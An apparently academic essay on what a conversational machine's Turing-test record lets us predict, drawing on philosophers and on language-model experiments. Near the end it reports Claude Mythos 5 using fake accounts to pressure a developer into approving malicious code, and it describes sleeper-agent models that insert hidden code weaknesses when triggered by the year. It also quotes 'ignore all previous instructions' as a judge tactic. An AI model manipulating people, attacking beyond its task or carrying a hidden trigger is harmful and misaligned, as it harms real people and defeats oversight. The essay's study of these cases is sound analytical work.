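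We have no sample for prediction C. Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half when we have observed nothing, which only expresses our ignorance. We could collect the right sample by asking the machine what it would do with various tasks, then giving it those tasks and comparing. If its actions matched its words 300 times out of 300, we could put the same bound of 1 per cent on the rate of mismatches in similar tasks. An owner might still find that too high, since one mistake in a hundred is more serious in someone's accounts than in a chat.

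### Other people's transcripts

So far we have assumed that the record can be trusted. Someone who only reads the transcripts has weaker evidence than the judges had, even if every word in them is accurate.

Shieber explains this by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering questions that the other chooses at random. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, rearranges its dots until it is hard to recognise, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so Victoria should believe him if he does it.

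A friend who later reads the list of questions and answers has much less reason to be convinced. Victoria knew the right answer each time, so she could have written the whole list without Peter. The friend also has to take her word that she chose at random and kept her choices secret.

A judge could likewise write both sides of a conversation. More often, the person giving a demonstration keeps to subjects the program handles well, and the transcript looks just like one from a fair test. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and says it has made many people in his field sceptical of published transcripts. Whoever publishes the transcripts may also have left out the failures. A program that passes one conversation in ten will produce about 300 good transcripts in 3,000 attempts.

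Shieber also gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is then talking to a person, so neither has reason to suspect a machine. If our 300 conversations took place in 150 simultaneous pairs, this program could have produced the entire record, but it would fail conversation 301 immediately if that judge came alone. Someone reading all the transcripts could notice that they came in matching pairs, but a judge who saw only one could not.

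A reviewer objected to Shieber that readers of scientific papers also rely on experiments they did not do. Shieber agreed, but said we trust published results because other people repeat the experiments, and we have found that fraud and failed repetitions are rare. We could come to trust a set of transcripts in the same way if judges with no connection to the makers kept getting similar results.

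We can also hold a few conversations ourselves, say ten, on subjects that we have told nobody about. If the program passed all ten, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 26 per cent, since the sample is small. But the result would be very good evidence that nobody had made up the published record or picked out the successes, because a program that passes only 10 per cent of conversations has one chance in ten billion of passing all ten.

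## Does it matter that the machine was built to imitate people?

Suppose the judges chose their subjects freely, nobody tampered with the transcripts, and the program has not changed. It may still bother us that the machine's makers wanted it to talk like a person and kept altering it until it did. Nobody did this to the stranger. Several philosophers have thought that such a history makes a machine's behaviour weaker evidence. Most of them were arguing about whether machines can think or feel, so we have to work out what their arguments imply for prediction.

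### The whim of the maker

In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots cannot have feelings because they are not alive. One of his reasons was that a robot does whatever someone programs it to do. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (Long, 2010) quotes his remark that a robot's behaviour "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". We could build a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather. A groan after lifting a piano would seem more appropriate, but we would have chosen it just as freely. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them. His argument does not depend on any particular technology, as Okamoto (2018) points out in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, so building better robots would not answer it.

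Programmers could have made our machine do almost anything, but we learn little from this about what it will do now that they have finished. The owner of an alarm clock can set it for any hour. If it has rung at seven for 300 mornings, we still expect it to ring at seven tomorrow, unless tomorrow is Saturday and we know that the owner sets it to get up for work. So Ziff's argument doesn't refute prediction A, and knowing what the makers wanted may even help us make it.

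The argument is a stronger objection to prediction C. When a removal man groans, we expect him to put the piano down soon, because tiredness causes him to do both. If a programmer has given a robot only the groan, it may groan and then carry pianos all night. Similarly, the machine could say it would report a bank error without having whatever causes a person both to say this and to do it.

Long traces the difference to needs and interests, which living things have and, in his view, machines lack. He takes part of the idea from Jay Rosenberg, who disagreed with him about whether a machine could ever think. Rosenberg compared Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to count, with Sarah and Washoe, two chimpanzees that learned to communicate with people. Nobody knew what use a horse would have for arithmetic. The chimpanzees communicated about tickling, car rides and bananas, which they plainly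 wanted. When a chimpanzee asks for a banana, we can predict what it will do if someone offers it one. Rosenberg objected that ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation therapist, did not care about anything, so its remarks did not express wants of this kind.

Even if Long is right that a machine has no interests except its designers', we can sometimes use their interests to predict what it will do. If a bank made our machine, it will very probably report errors that favour the customer, whatever it has told the judges.

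We can also find out whether a machine's words are a good guide without settling whether it means them. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) argues that we would act on what a robot like C-3PO in *Star Wars* told us, as we do with other people, and that treating its words as mere noises "would cost us dearly". That seems right about C-3PO, whose companions have had many chances to see what happens when they ignore him, but our judges have had no such chance with the machine.

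### The phonograph and the brain operation

Putnam (1964) answered two related arguments in *Robots* without saying whose they were. His example is Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as a human.

Some people say that a robot only plays behaviour, as a phonograph record plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam accepts this about a robot whose brain is a library of routines its programmer imagined in detail. But a robot might also start out as helpless as a baby, learn as it grows up among people and one day make a joke its programmer had never thought of. The programmer would then have invented "a system which could one day produce new jokes", not the joke itself.

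This answer makes prediction harder. Anyone who has read a phonograph record's sleeve knows what the record will play. But Putnam says that the programmer of a robot like Oscar would not generally know how it would behave in real life, just as a psychologist who knew every law of human psychology might be little better than the rest of us at predicting people. If our machine learns as Oscar does, its makers' plans are less useful to us, and we have to rely more on watching it.

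Other people say that a robot has no character, since someone could reprogram it tomorrow to do the opposite of what it has always done. They add that a human reprogrammed by surgeons would be a monster. Putnam replies that if an operation turned a criminal into a good citizen, he would not be a monster as long as he could still learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal. He says that Oscar can be reprogrammed only to the extent that a human can.

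It is much easier to replace a program than to reprogram a person, and this matters for prediction even if it doesn't matter for whether Oscar is conscious. But it only gives us a reason to ask how likely anyone is to alter the machine before conversation 301. If the machine is in a locked room and nobody has the key, the possibility of reprogramming it is no reason to expect a failure.

Putnam also reports an argument that Ziff made to him in conversation. If something looks like a flower and grows in the garden like a flower, but turns out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam thought that structure decides the question for plants because they don't do much, but that behaviour and how it is organised should count for more in something that acts like a person. A gardener who saw the gears would stop expecting seeds, but she might still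 expect the petals to open in the morning as they always have.

Putnam thought all these arguments fail because they rely on facts that could turn out to be true of us. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated our every word, the arguments would prove that we are not conscious, which is absurd. If we discovered the same thing about the stranger, we would not expect him to talk nonsense at supper, though we might reasonably wonder what his creators had planned for later.

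But Oscar is assumed to obey the same psychological laws as people, and we know only that our machine has behaved like a person in one sort of situation. Putnam distinguishes obeying the same laws from behaving similarly, since two people can obey the same laws and behave quite differently. If we knew that our machine obeyed the same laws as we do, we could use everything we know about people to predict B and C, and its origin would hardly matter.

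### Following a program

James Moor first described the Turing test as a source of inductive evidence in 1976, and he defended this view again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor 2001). He did not equate thinking with passing the test. We believe that other people think because this is part of our best explanation of what they do, and a machine's performance could give us a similar reason to believe that it thinks. But we would have to be ready to change our minds. As Proudfoot notes, an impressive performance in one game would not oblige us to ignore poor performances in later ones.

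Douglas Stalker replied in *Why Machines Can't Think* (1978) that we can explain the machine's behaviour better without supposing that it thinks. Its physical structure, its program and what the judges type to it together account for every reply. We credit other people with thought partly because we have no such account of them.

Moor answered in the same year that the two explanations need not compete, because we can explain the same behaviour at several levels. Explaining what a machine does by its circuits does not rule out explaining it by its program, and explaining it by its program need not rule out explaining it by thinking. Similarly, if we had a full account of someone's nerves, we would not conclude that he had never thought.

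This reply seems to me correct as far as it goes, but some programs do undermine the explanation in terms of thought. We learn almost nothing from being told that a machine follows a program, since every computer does, but if we are told that the program looks up its next line in a table, we know that prediction B will fail, which we would not have expected of a thinker. Stalker's kind of explanation weakens the record as evidence only when someone supplies the explanation and it includes a limit or a trick of this sort.

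Proudfoot argues instead that Moor mistook Turing's aim. She points to a 1948 report in which Turing described an early version of his game. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and an operator, B, works out a chess program's moves with pencil and paper. C plays against either A or the program, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a less tidy version of this experiment. In the same report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One man might consider a machine intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

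If intelligence partly depends on how observers respond, as Proudfoot thinks Turing believed, then the judges' responses are not evidence of a hidden state that would exist without them, and Moor would be wrong to use the record as such evidence. The record might still be useful for prediction, because whether C will again be unable to tell the program from A in next week's game does not depend on what we decide about intelligence.

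Turing's remark also suggests that the people most impressed by a machine may be the worst at predicting it. Someone who has worked out the program's rules can predict its next move, and so is little tempted to call it intelligent. When a machine seems intelligent, we should therefore be careful about concluding that we know what it will do.

### Great cities and rats

Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985) explains why a short test can support broad conclusions and when it can't. In his example test, a city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings) for lunch. There is more to a great city than these four things, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have good bookshops, several hospitals and much else, so a visitor can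 learn a lot about it from a short list.

He calls the corresponding idea about conversation the quick-probe assumption. It holds that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. The judge asks just a few questions, but if they are hard enough, only something with wide abilities could answer them.

The test becomes unreliable once people in a town know what is on the list. Dennett imagines that Great Falls, Montana, sets out to qualify as a great city. The town could hire about forty musicians, ten basketball players and a cook who makes dumplings quickly, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. A visitor who then inferred that Great Falls had good bookshops would be making a mistake, though the same inference had worked in every city where nobody knew about the test.

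Dennett could not imagine why Great Falls would bother, but the makers of conversational programs have reasons to, including prizes. In a foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett calls the test a "conversation-stopper" and says Turing did not intend it for the contests people later held, though he thinks Turing would have been delighted anyway.

Suppose nobody had heard of the Turing test, and some engineers wrote a program to track rats across a city. If someone chatted with it for fun and it talked well enough to pass the test, that would be astonishing, and far better evidence of wide ability than a pass by a program whose makers had spent years on conversation. The engineers would have had no reason to give the rat-tracker a store of charming replies. If it could talk about sonnets, the most likely explanation would seem to be that it had some general ability, which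 they had either needed for tracking rats or produced without meaning to.

A judge in the Turing test may ask about anything, while the test for a great city checks only a few fixed items. A town that had to prepare for every possible visitor would end up with the bookshops and hospitals too, and would be a great city. Preparing a program for an unrestricted test might likewise require the very abilities that the test is meant to detect.

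How far this reply works depends on whether the makers have to prepare for every question or only for what judges tend to do. ELIZA's makers did not need to give it any knowledge of the world, because the kind of therapist it imitated often just turns the patient's remarks into questions. A judge who is enjoying himself may never find out how little information a program has. Dennett deliberately probed CYRUS, a program that held facts about Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. CYRUS could work out that Vance's wife had probably met the wife of the Israeli prime minister, and when. Dennett asked it whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, to test whether it could identify Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher as women. It could not answer yes or no.

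The judges in the 300 recorded conversations were free to ask such questions, but we don't know how many did. If most of them asked about things like the weather and holidays, the makers had fairly few topics to prepare for.

### Butterflies and robots

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober give the most careful version of the argument from imitation in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness* (2024), whose second half is about robots. In their account, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and an audience. The model has a surface feature that goes with another feature, as a monarch butterfly's orange and black wings go with a nasty taste. The audience, here birds, treats the wings as a sign of the taste. The mimic has similar wings because birds respond to them this way.

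In our machine, the surface feature is talking like a person, and the further feature could be anything that normally goes with such talk. For Schwitzgebel and Pober, it is consciousness. They argue that if engineers designed a robot to behave like us for the benefit of a human audience, we can't infer from its behaviour alone that it is conscious. They think we should presume that aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways were conscious, because nobody had shaped the aliens to seem so to us, and in this respect they are like the rat-tracker.

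The argument also applies to predictions. People who talk sensibly about their accounts have a fair chance of managing them sensibly. If a machine talks that way because its makers wanted to impress judges, the usual link between talk and conduct may be missing. Long mentions evidence that human emotions depend on chemicals that cells release. If they do, a person can grow irritable in the ninth hour of a conversation without anyone having planned it. A machine will do the same only if someone planned it or if its makers trained it on examples of tired people talking.

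A mimic can still have the further feature, and Schwitzgebel and Pober do not claim otherwise. For a long time, naturalists used the viceroy, which looks very like the monarch, as a standard example of a tasty butterfly with a false warning. In 1991, David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that they had removed the wings from butterflies and fed the rest to blackbirds, and that the birds disliked the viceroys about as much as the monarchs. Naturalists could not tell how a viceroy tasted from its wings or from their resemblance to a monarch's, so they had to test it on birds.

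Imitating something well may also require having it. We can fake a limp without a bad leg, but we can't correctly answer a thousand new addition problems without some way of adding. Similarly, a machine that always correctly recalls what a judge said three hours ago has kept the information somewhere, and it would be odd to say it was only imitating a memory.

This reply is strong for capacities that the judges have tested, and it helps with B to the extent that short conversations require the same capacities as long ones. It helps much less with C. To imitate an honest bookkeeper's conversation, the machine needs to know what an honest bookkeeper would say, and a dishonest bookkeeper knows that too. So the machine can talk like an honest bookkeeper without being honest with money, whereas it can't reliably answer sums in conversation without being able to add.

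### How far the record should move us

We can show with a little arithmetic how a machine's origin changes what we may infer from its record. The figures are illustrative, not measured. We say a machine has *general ability* if it can hold nearly any conversation that a person can, including long ones on unfamiliar subjects. We compare two machines with the same record of 300 passes. The makers of one wanted it to pass, and the makers of the other had a different purpose.

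Suppose that before seeing the record we give each machine a 10 per cent chance of having general ability, so the odds are 1 to 9. A machine with general ability would produce such a record 90 per cent of the time. A machine without it would do so only 0.1 per cent of the time if nobody had prepared it for the test, but 30 per cent of the time if its makers had. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by how many times more likely the record is with the ability than without it. We therefore multiply by 900 for the unprepared machine, which makes its odds 100 to 1, and by 3 for the prepared one, which makes its odds 1 to 3.

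| | Built for another purpose | Built to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of general ability before the record | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the record with general ability | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the record without it | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of general ability after the record | 99% | 25% |
| Chance of passing a ten-hour conversation | 79% | 22% |

The last row assumes that a machine with general ability would pass a ten-hour conversation 80 per cent of the time, and a machine without it 2 per cent. On these figures, we should expect prediction B to hold for the unprepared machine and fail for the prepared one, even though their transcripts might be equally good.

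Another 300 short conversations would barely help, because a prepared machine that has got through 300 without general ability will probably get through 300 more. If it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, against 99 per cent for a machine with the ability, a second perfect record raises the probability of general ability only from 25 per cent to 26. A single successful ten-hour conversation would raise it from 25 per cent to 93, because we assumed that a machine without general ability would hardly ever manage one. But once the makers learn that judges hold ten-hour conversations, they can prepare for those too. If their preparation gave a machine without the ability a 40 per cent chance of passing, a success would raise the probability of general ability only from 25 per cent to 40.

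The starting figure of 10 per cent also matters, and it need not be the same for both machines. Most of us would think a rat-tracking program very unlikely to have general ability. If we gave it one chance in a thousand, the record would still leave us slightly below 50 per cent, and we would probably check whether a colleague was typing the replies. Makers who try to pass the test, however, may often end up building general ability because they find no easier way. If half of all machines built for the test had it, the same record would take us from 50 per cent to 75.

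Prediction A holds up well for the prepared machine whether it has general ability or a very good set of tricks, because whatever it has is evidently enough for five minutes.

The machine's history could spoil even prediction A in one way. Suppose the makers tried a thousand versions of the program, each of which would pass 98 per cent of conversations, and kept one that happened to pass 300 in a row. Any one version has about a 1 in 430 chance of doing that, so we should expect two or three of the thousand to do it by luck. The chosen version would still fail one conversation in fifty, but the usual calculation from 300 passes would suggest that it almost certainly failed less than one in a hundred. We can avoid this mistake by counting only conversations that took place after the makers chose the version.

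### Written, programmed and trained

We should expect machines built to imitate people to behave quite differently from one another. The simplest, like Block's look-up machine, give replies that people wrote in advance, and the phonograph argument holds for them. Their transcripts record how well the writers anticipated what the judges would say.

Other machines follow general rules that programmers wrote. A machine with a rule for remembering the judge's name will handle any name, even one nobody has used before, so a few successes with names are a good reason to expect more. But if the programmer wrote a rule only for names, those successes are no reason to expect the machine to remember an address. We can predict these machines quite well from what their designers intended, because someone had to think of each rule.

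The makers of a trained system, such as a language model, do not write the rules for its replies. They choose a target and use a training procedure to bring the output closer to it. At first the target is usually the next piece of some text, mostly written by people, and later it is often a reply that people would rate highly. Nobody wrote the system's jokes, so Putnam's answer to the phonograph argument applies. The mimicry argument applies too, because the procedure selected for resemblance to what people write and then for making a good impression on an audience.

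The breadth of the training makes some difference to B. A program prepared for conversations about holidays is prepared for little else. A system trained on text about almost everything has had to match sums, quarrels, recipes and court reports, and often it could do so only by learning the regularities that produced them. New subjects should therefore worry us less than they would with ELIZA, though length might still be a concern if most of the training examples were short.

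A trained imitator may also be able to do more than it shows. A machine that copies the mistaken addition in Turing's sample conversation may well be able to add correctly, and someone who judged its ability to keep a ledger from that conversation would underestimate it.

To assess C, we would want to know what the makers rewarded. If they rewarded only what the machine typed, we should expect it to speak well about reporting bank errors, whatever it would do with the accounts. If they also gave it accounts to manage and checked the books afterwards, its training covered some of the conduct that C is about. Even then, they rewarded books that satisfied the checkers, which the machine could produce either by managing the accounts honestly or by hiding its errors.

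### Candidates, flatterers and swindlers

People also shape what they say for an audience. A job candidate may have rehearsed her answer about the time she resolved a conflict at work. A school inspector may find that some fourteen-year-olds discuss the French Revolution brilliantly, know a great deal about prime numbers and can all play something from *The Magic Flute*. If he then learns that the head teacher knew his favourite questions and has taught nothing else for three years, he will still believe the children can do these things, but he will stop inferring that they know other subjects, such as geography.

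The inspector can still predict many things the children never rehearsed, such as that they will find their own way home. He bases this on their being children, not on what they said about the Girondins. When we discover that a machine's makers prepared it for our questions, we have much less other knowledge to base predictions on.

A flatterer predictably agrees with whomever he is talking to, so his opinions are a poor guide to what he will do when his listeners want different things. We can often expose him by getting two people with opposite views to compare what he told them. Judges could do the same with our machine. If it told one judge that it would always report a bank error, and told another, who had complained about banks, that it would keep the money, then at least one of those statements is a bad basis for prediction C.

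Swindlers are harder to predict, because they know that we judge them by their record. A man who plans to borrow a large sum and disappear may first borrow several small ones and repay each on time. His record is genuine, and it is good evidence that he will repay the next small loan. But it would mislead us about the large one, because he repaid the small ones to get it. Knowing that he wants the money, we can at least guess when he will stop repaying.

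A machine can mislead us in the same way without any such plan. The viceroy butterfly does not intend to deceive birds, and a program whose makers rewarded it for sounding honest may have nothing like a motive. We would then have no motive to discover, and no obvious way to tell when its behavior might change.

An employer who suspects that a new bookkeeper has rehearsed her answers about honesty can test her instead of asking more questions. He can leave a small error in the accounts, tell nobody, and see whether she reports it. We could test the machine the same way, provided its makers had not heard about the error and prepared it for that too.

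## Experiments on predicting language models from their conversations

We can check predictions A, B and C against experiments on some real language models. Many of these models are already old. GPT-4.5, which won the first contest below, dates from February 2025, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6. The exact success rates therefore matter less to us than how much they changed when researchers varied the questions, the instructions or the circumstances.

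### One model, two sets of instructions

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-player game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego, then repeated it with 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes. The results cover 1,023 games.

The language models GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The long set also told it to act like a slightly nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who mostly types fewer than five words at a time, leaves out full stops and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist, also took part, as did GPT-4o, an older OpenAI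 model, with the short instructions. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the personality | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the personality | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

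GPT-4.5 with the personality won 73 per cent of its games. A perfect imitator would win about half, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the people it played against. Jones and Bergen chose the personality after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, but the 73 per cent comes from new games, so it doesn't include any luck that helped this combination win the trials.

This is encouraging for prediction A. Someone who saw GPT-4.5 beat the undergraduates and predicted that it would also beat the people on Prolific would have been right. The same approach would have given the wrong prediction for LLaMa-3.1, which lost slightly more than half its games against the undergraduates but won almost two thirds against the people on Prolific. The undergraduates may have been harder to fool because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang and places to have lunch.

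GPT-4.5 succeeded half as often without the personality, although the model was the same. The record belongs to the model and its instructions together, so knowing only that "GPT-4.5" has a good record isn't enough to predict its next game. Jones and Bergen ask whether the success is due to the model or to the people who wrote the instructions, and call this "a distinction without a difference", since ELIZA also owed its successes to its programmer. That seems fair for assigning credit, but the distinction matters for prediction, because whoever runs the machine can replace the instructions in seconds without changing the model.

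The instructions also listed news stories up to March 2025, because the model's training had ended before those events. Without an update to the list, a judge that summer could have exposed the model by asking about the previous week, however good its record had been until then. Block's machine, with its stock of recorded conversations, had the same weakness.

The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried this. If the judge in conversation 301 has read about these tactics, the earlier games are a poor guide to how that conversation will go. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. The results therefore also depend on what people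 expect of machines, and a machine that never changes could start to fail because the public has got used to machines like it.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks of style can't explain the result, since the program had to seem more human than a real person did. This is only partly convincing. A witness who types four words at a time gives the judge very little evidence, and the median game contained just eight messages. We can't tell from such games whether the program would have passed as a nineteen-year-old for ten hours.

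### Abilities that go together in people

Prediction B requires the machine to cope with new subjects and to keep going for ten hours, and researchers have mostly studied these separately. If a stranger answers a hard physics question, we expect him to manage simple sums, because people who can do such physics can nearly always add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this kind of inference about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

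For most pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would, and by its estimates a wrong answer changes people's minds 46 per cent of the time and a right one 32 per cent. They then compared people's likely expectations with how eight language models performed. If users trusted a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched their expectations best. If a wrong answer would harm users 99 times as much as a right one would help them, GPT-4 matched worst, apparently because its good answers had made people overconfident. This last result is weak because all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 and came from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions.

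The same paper gives a clearer, imaginary example of the danger. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Hardly any student is like the second model, so a user who sees it handle the harder subject will probably trust it with the easier one. That user may get more mistakes than a user of the weaker model, who trusts it only with arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues also found real cases like this. LLaMa-2 correctly kept track of three people's positions in a football match as they swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question.

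The people in this survey saw only one answer at a time and didn't know which model had given it. Someone who had read 300 conversations with a single machine might learn its peculiar pattern of strengths and predict it much better.

Exams rely on people's abilities being correlated. We can't ask a student about every possible haiku, but if she says a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, we can be fairly sure she will recognise one. A student who believes the middle line has eight syllables will misjudge haikus in a consistent way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, express this idea mathematically. Let *c* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept from everything else, and let *H* be the set of all the ways people sort them, right or wrong. A *keystone* is a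 minimal set of questions such that any member of *H* that agrees with *c* on those questions must be *c* itself.

So a person who gets the keystone questions right has understood the concept. We can conclude the same about a machine only if we know that its way of sorting is in *H*. The machine that was right about every prime number except the one nobody had asked about is outside *H*, because no person misunderstands prime numbers like that. This is why the proof about unasked questions, which we could ignore with a stranger, is harder to ignore with a machine.

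To test whether language models go wrong in these ways, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven of them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples it was shown. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 means pure guessing.) It failed 40 per cent of the time when it had to write its own example or edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

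The study did not give the same tasks to people, so the 28 and 40 per cent figures are hard to interpret. Some tasks involved judging whether a post on an internet forum showed a particular bias, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a friend's account of a bad relationship. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, including the rhyming case, which is better evidence than the averages.

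They also checked whether the models were at least consistent. Each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time, but those of o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, conflicted less than 2 per cent of the time. So knowing that a system was a language model was not enough to predict how consistent it would be, just as knowing it was a computer program was not enough to predict whether it could converse.

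Asking more questions helped only a little. When the researchers counted only cases in which a model had both defined the concept and correctly classified several examples, its success on further examples rose modestly. So a judge who hears our machine explain the sonnet well should still ask it to write one.

### Predicting from measured abilities

We could also try to predict a machine's success on new subjects without assuming that its abilities are correlated in the way ours are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an average score is little use for this. If a model scores 79.8 per cent in a mathematics competition, we can't tell from that average whether it will solve the next problem, or even whether it is more likely to solve an easy problem than a hard one.

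Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales, most of which measure how much the question demands of an ability, such as logical reasoning, or of knowledge in a particular field. The levels run from 0 to "5 or above". In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally isn't looking, and we have to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. From a model's past answers, they estimate the level it can manage on each scale. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, we should expect it to fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

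They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and to 15 models. A simple statistical predictor then used the ratings to forecast whether a given model would get a given question right, and did better than predictors that used the questions' wording. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it, which are the cases that matter for B.

We could treat our record in the same way, by rating what each of the 300 conversations demanded. If the judges mostly asked about holidays, we learn that the machine can meet low demands, but little about how it would handle a conversation on contract law. One of the scales also relates to length. If a machine gets 95 per cent of simple sums right, it will get all the sums in an exercise of ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, even though the sums are no harder.

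However, Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will answer correctly, and passing as a person sometimes requires not answering correctly. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something were especially likely to be right. So a machine that could meet every demand on all 18 scales might fail B because it knows too much.

### Longer conversations

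In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split instructions that models usually receive all at once into pieces, which a simulated user revealed during a conversation. The models scored 90 per cent on average when they had the full instructions from the start, and 65 per cent when they received the same information in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, and in every model from a small version of LLaMa to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then among the best. A model that went wrong early in the conversation tended not to recover.

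This counts against B, because the models could do the tasks and failed only because of how the conversation went. Anyone who had predicted their performance in the longer conversations from single answers would have overestimated it by 25 points. But a judge who chats with a machine for ten hours is not usually revealing the requirements of a task bit by bit, and people may also do badly when they learn requirements late.

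In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use results like these to answer the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues add that the impression could be mistaken even if the model stayed consistent. This objection doesn't affect B, which is only about what the machine does.

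The models that Laban and colleagues tested are also out of date. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes systems that do long, multi-step tasks and need less and less supervision. We can conclude from the 25 points that length can be a separate obstacle, but not how large an obstacle it is for a current model.

### Saying and doing

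Testing prediction C requires comparing what a machine says about itself with what it does. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires designed for people, then tasks that should reveal the same traits through behavior such as taking risks, admitting uncertainty or resisting pressure to agree with the user. Models trained as assistants described themselves fairly consistently, and the traits they reported were related to one another much as they are in people. But these self-descriptions didn't reliably predict how the models behaved in the tasks, and where the two were related, the relationship often differed from the one found in people.

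People describe themselves imperfectly too, so some mismatch between what the machine says about itself and what it does would be no reason to trust it less than the stranger. Another of Han's results is more worrying. Instructing a model to adopt a certain personality changed its description of itself as intended, but changed its behaviour little or inconsistently. A page about personality doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. An owner could use a similar page to make our machine sound like a scrupulous bookkeeper, and Han's evidence suggests that this should hardly change how we expect it to keep the accounts.

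One possible reason is that a model confined to conversation has had nothing to act on. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that change what they do when they find something out. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look. A program that only exchanges text can't, so Shanahan thinks we should be careful about saying that it believes the pot is full. He thinks we can be less careful as such programs gain cameras, web access or a robot arm. The bank error is a similar case, because a machine that only talks has never had to find an error. If someone lets it keep accounts, we can start to collect the evidence that C needs.

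AISI collected some evidence by accident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test of hacking skills it was taking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar things, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

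The model said what an attack would do but didn't promise to refrain, so this isn't quite a failure of C. But if a stranger told us that something would harm real people, most of us would take that as a reason to expect him not to do it, and the same inference about Mythos 5 would often have been wrong.

### Models that respond to the year

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained real language models to do much the same thing as the imaginary date-conditional program with one extra line. The models wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through the usual kinds of safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model against prompts that had set off bad behaviour sometimes just taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

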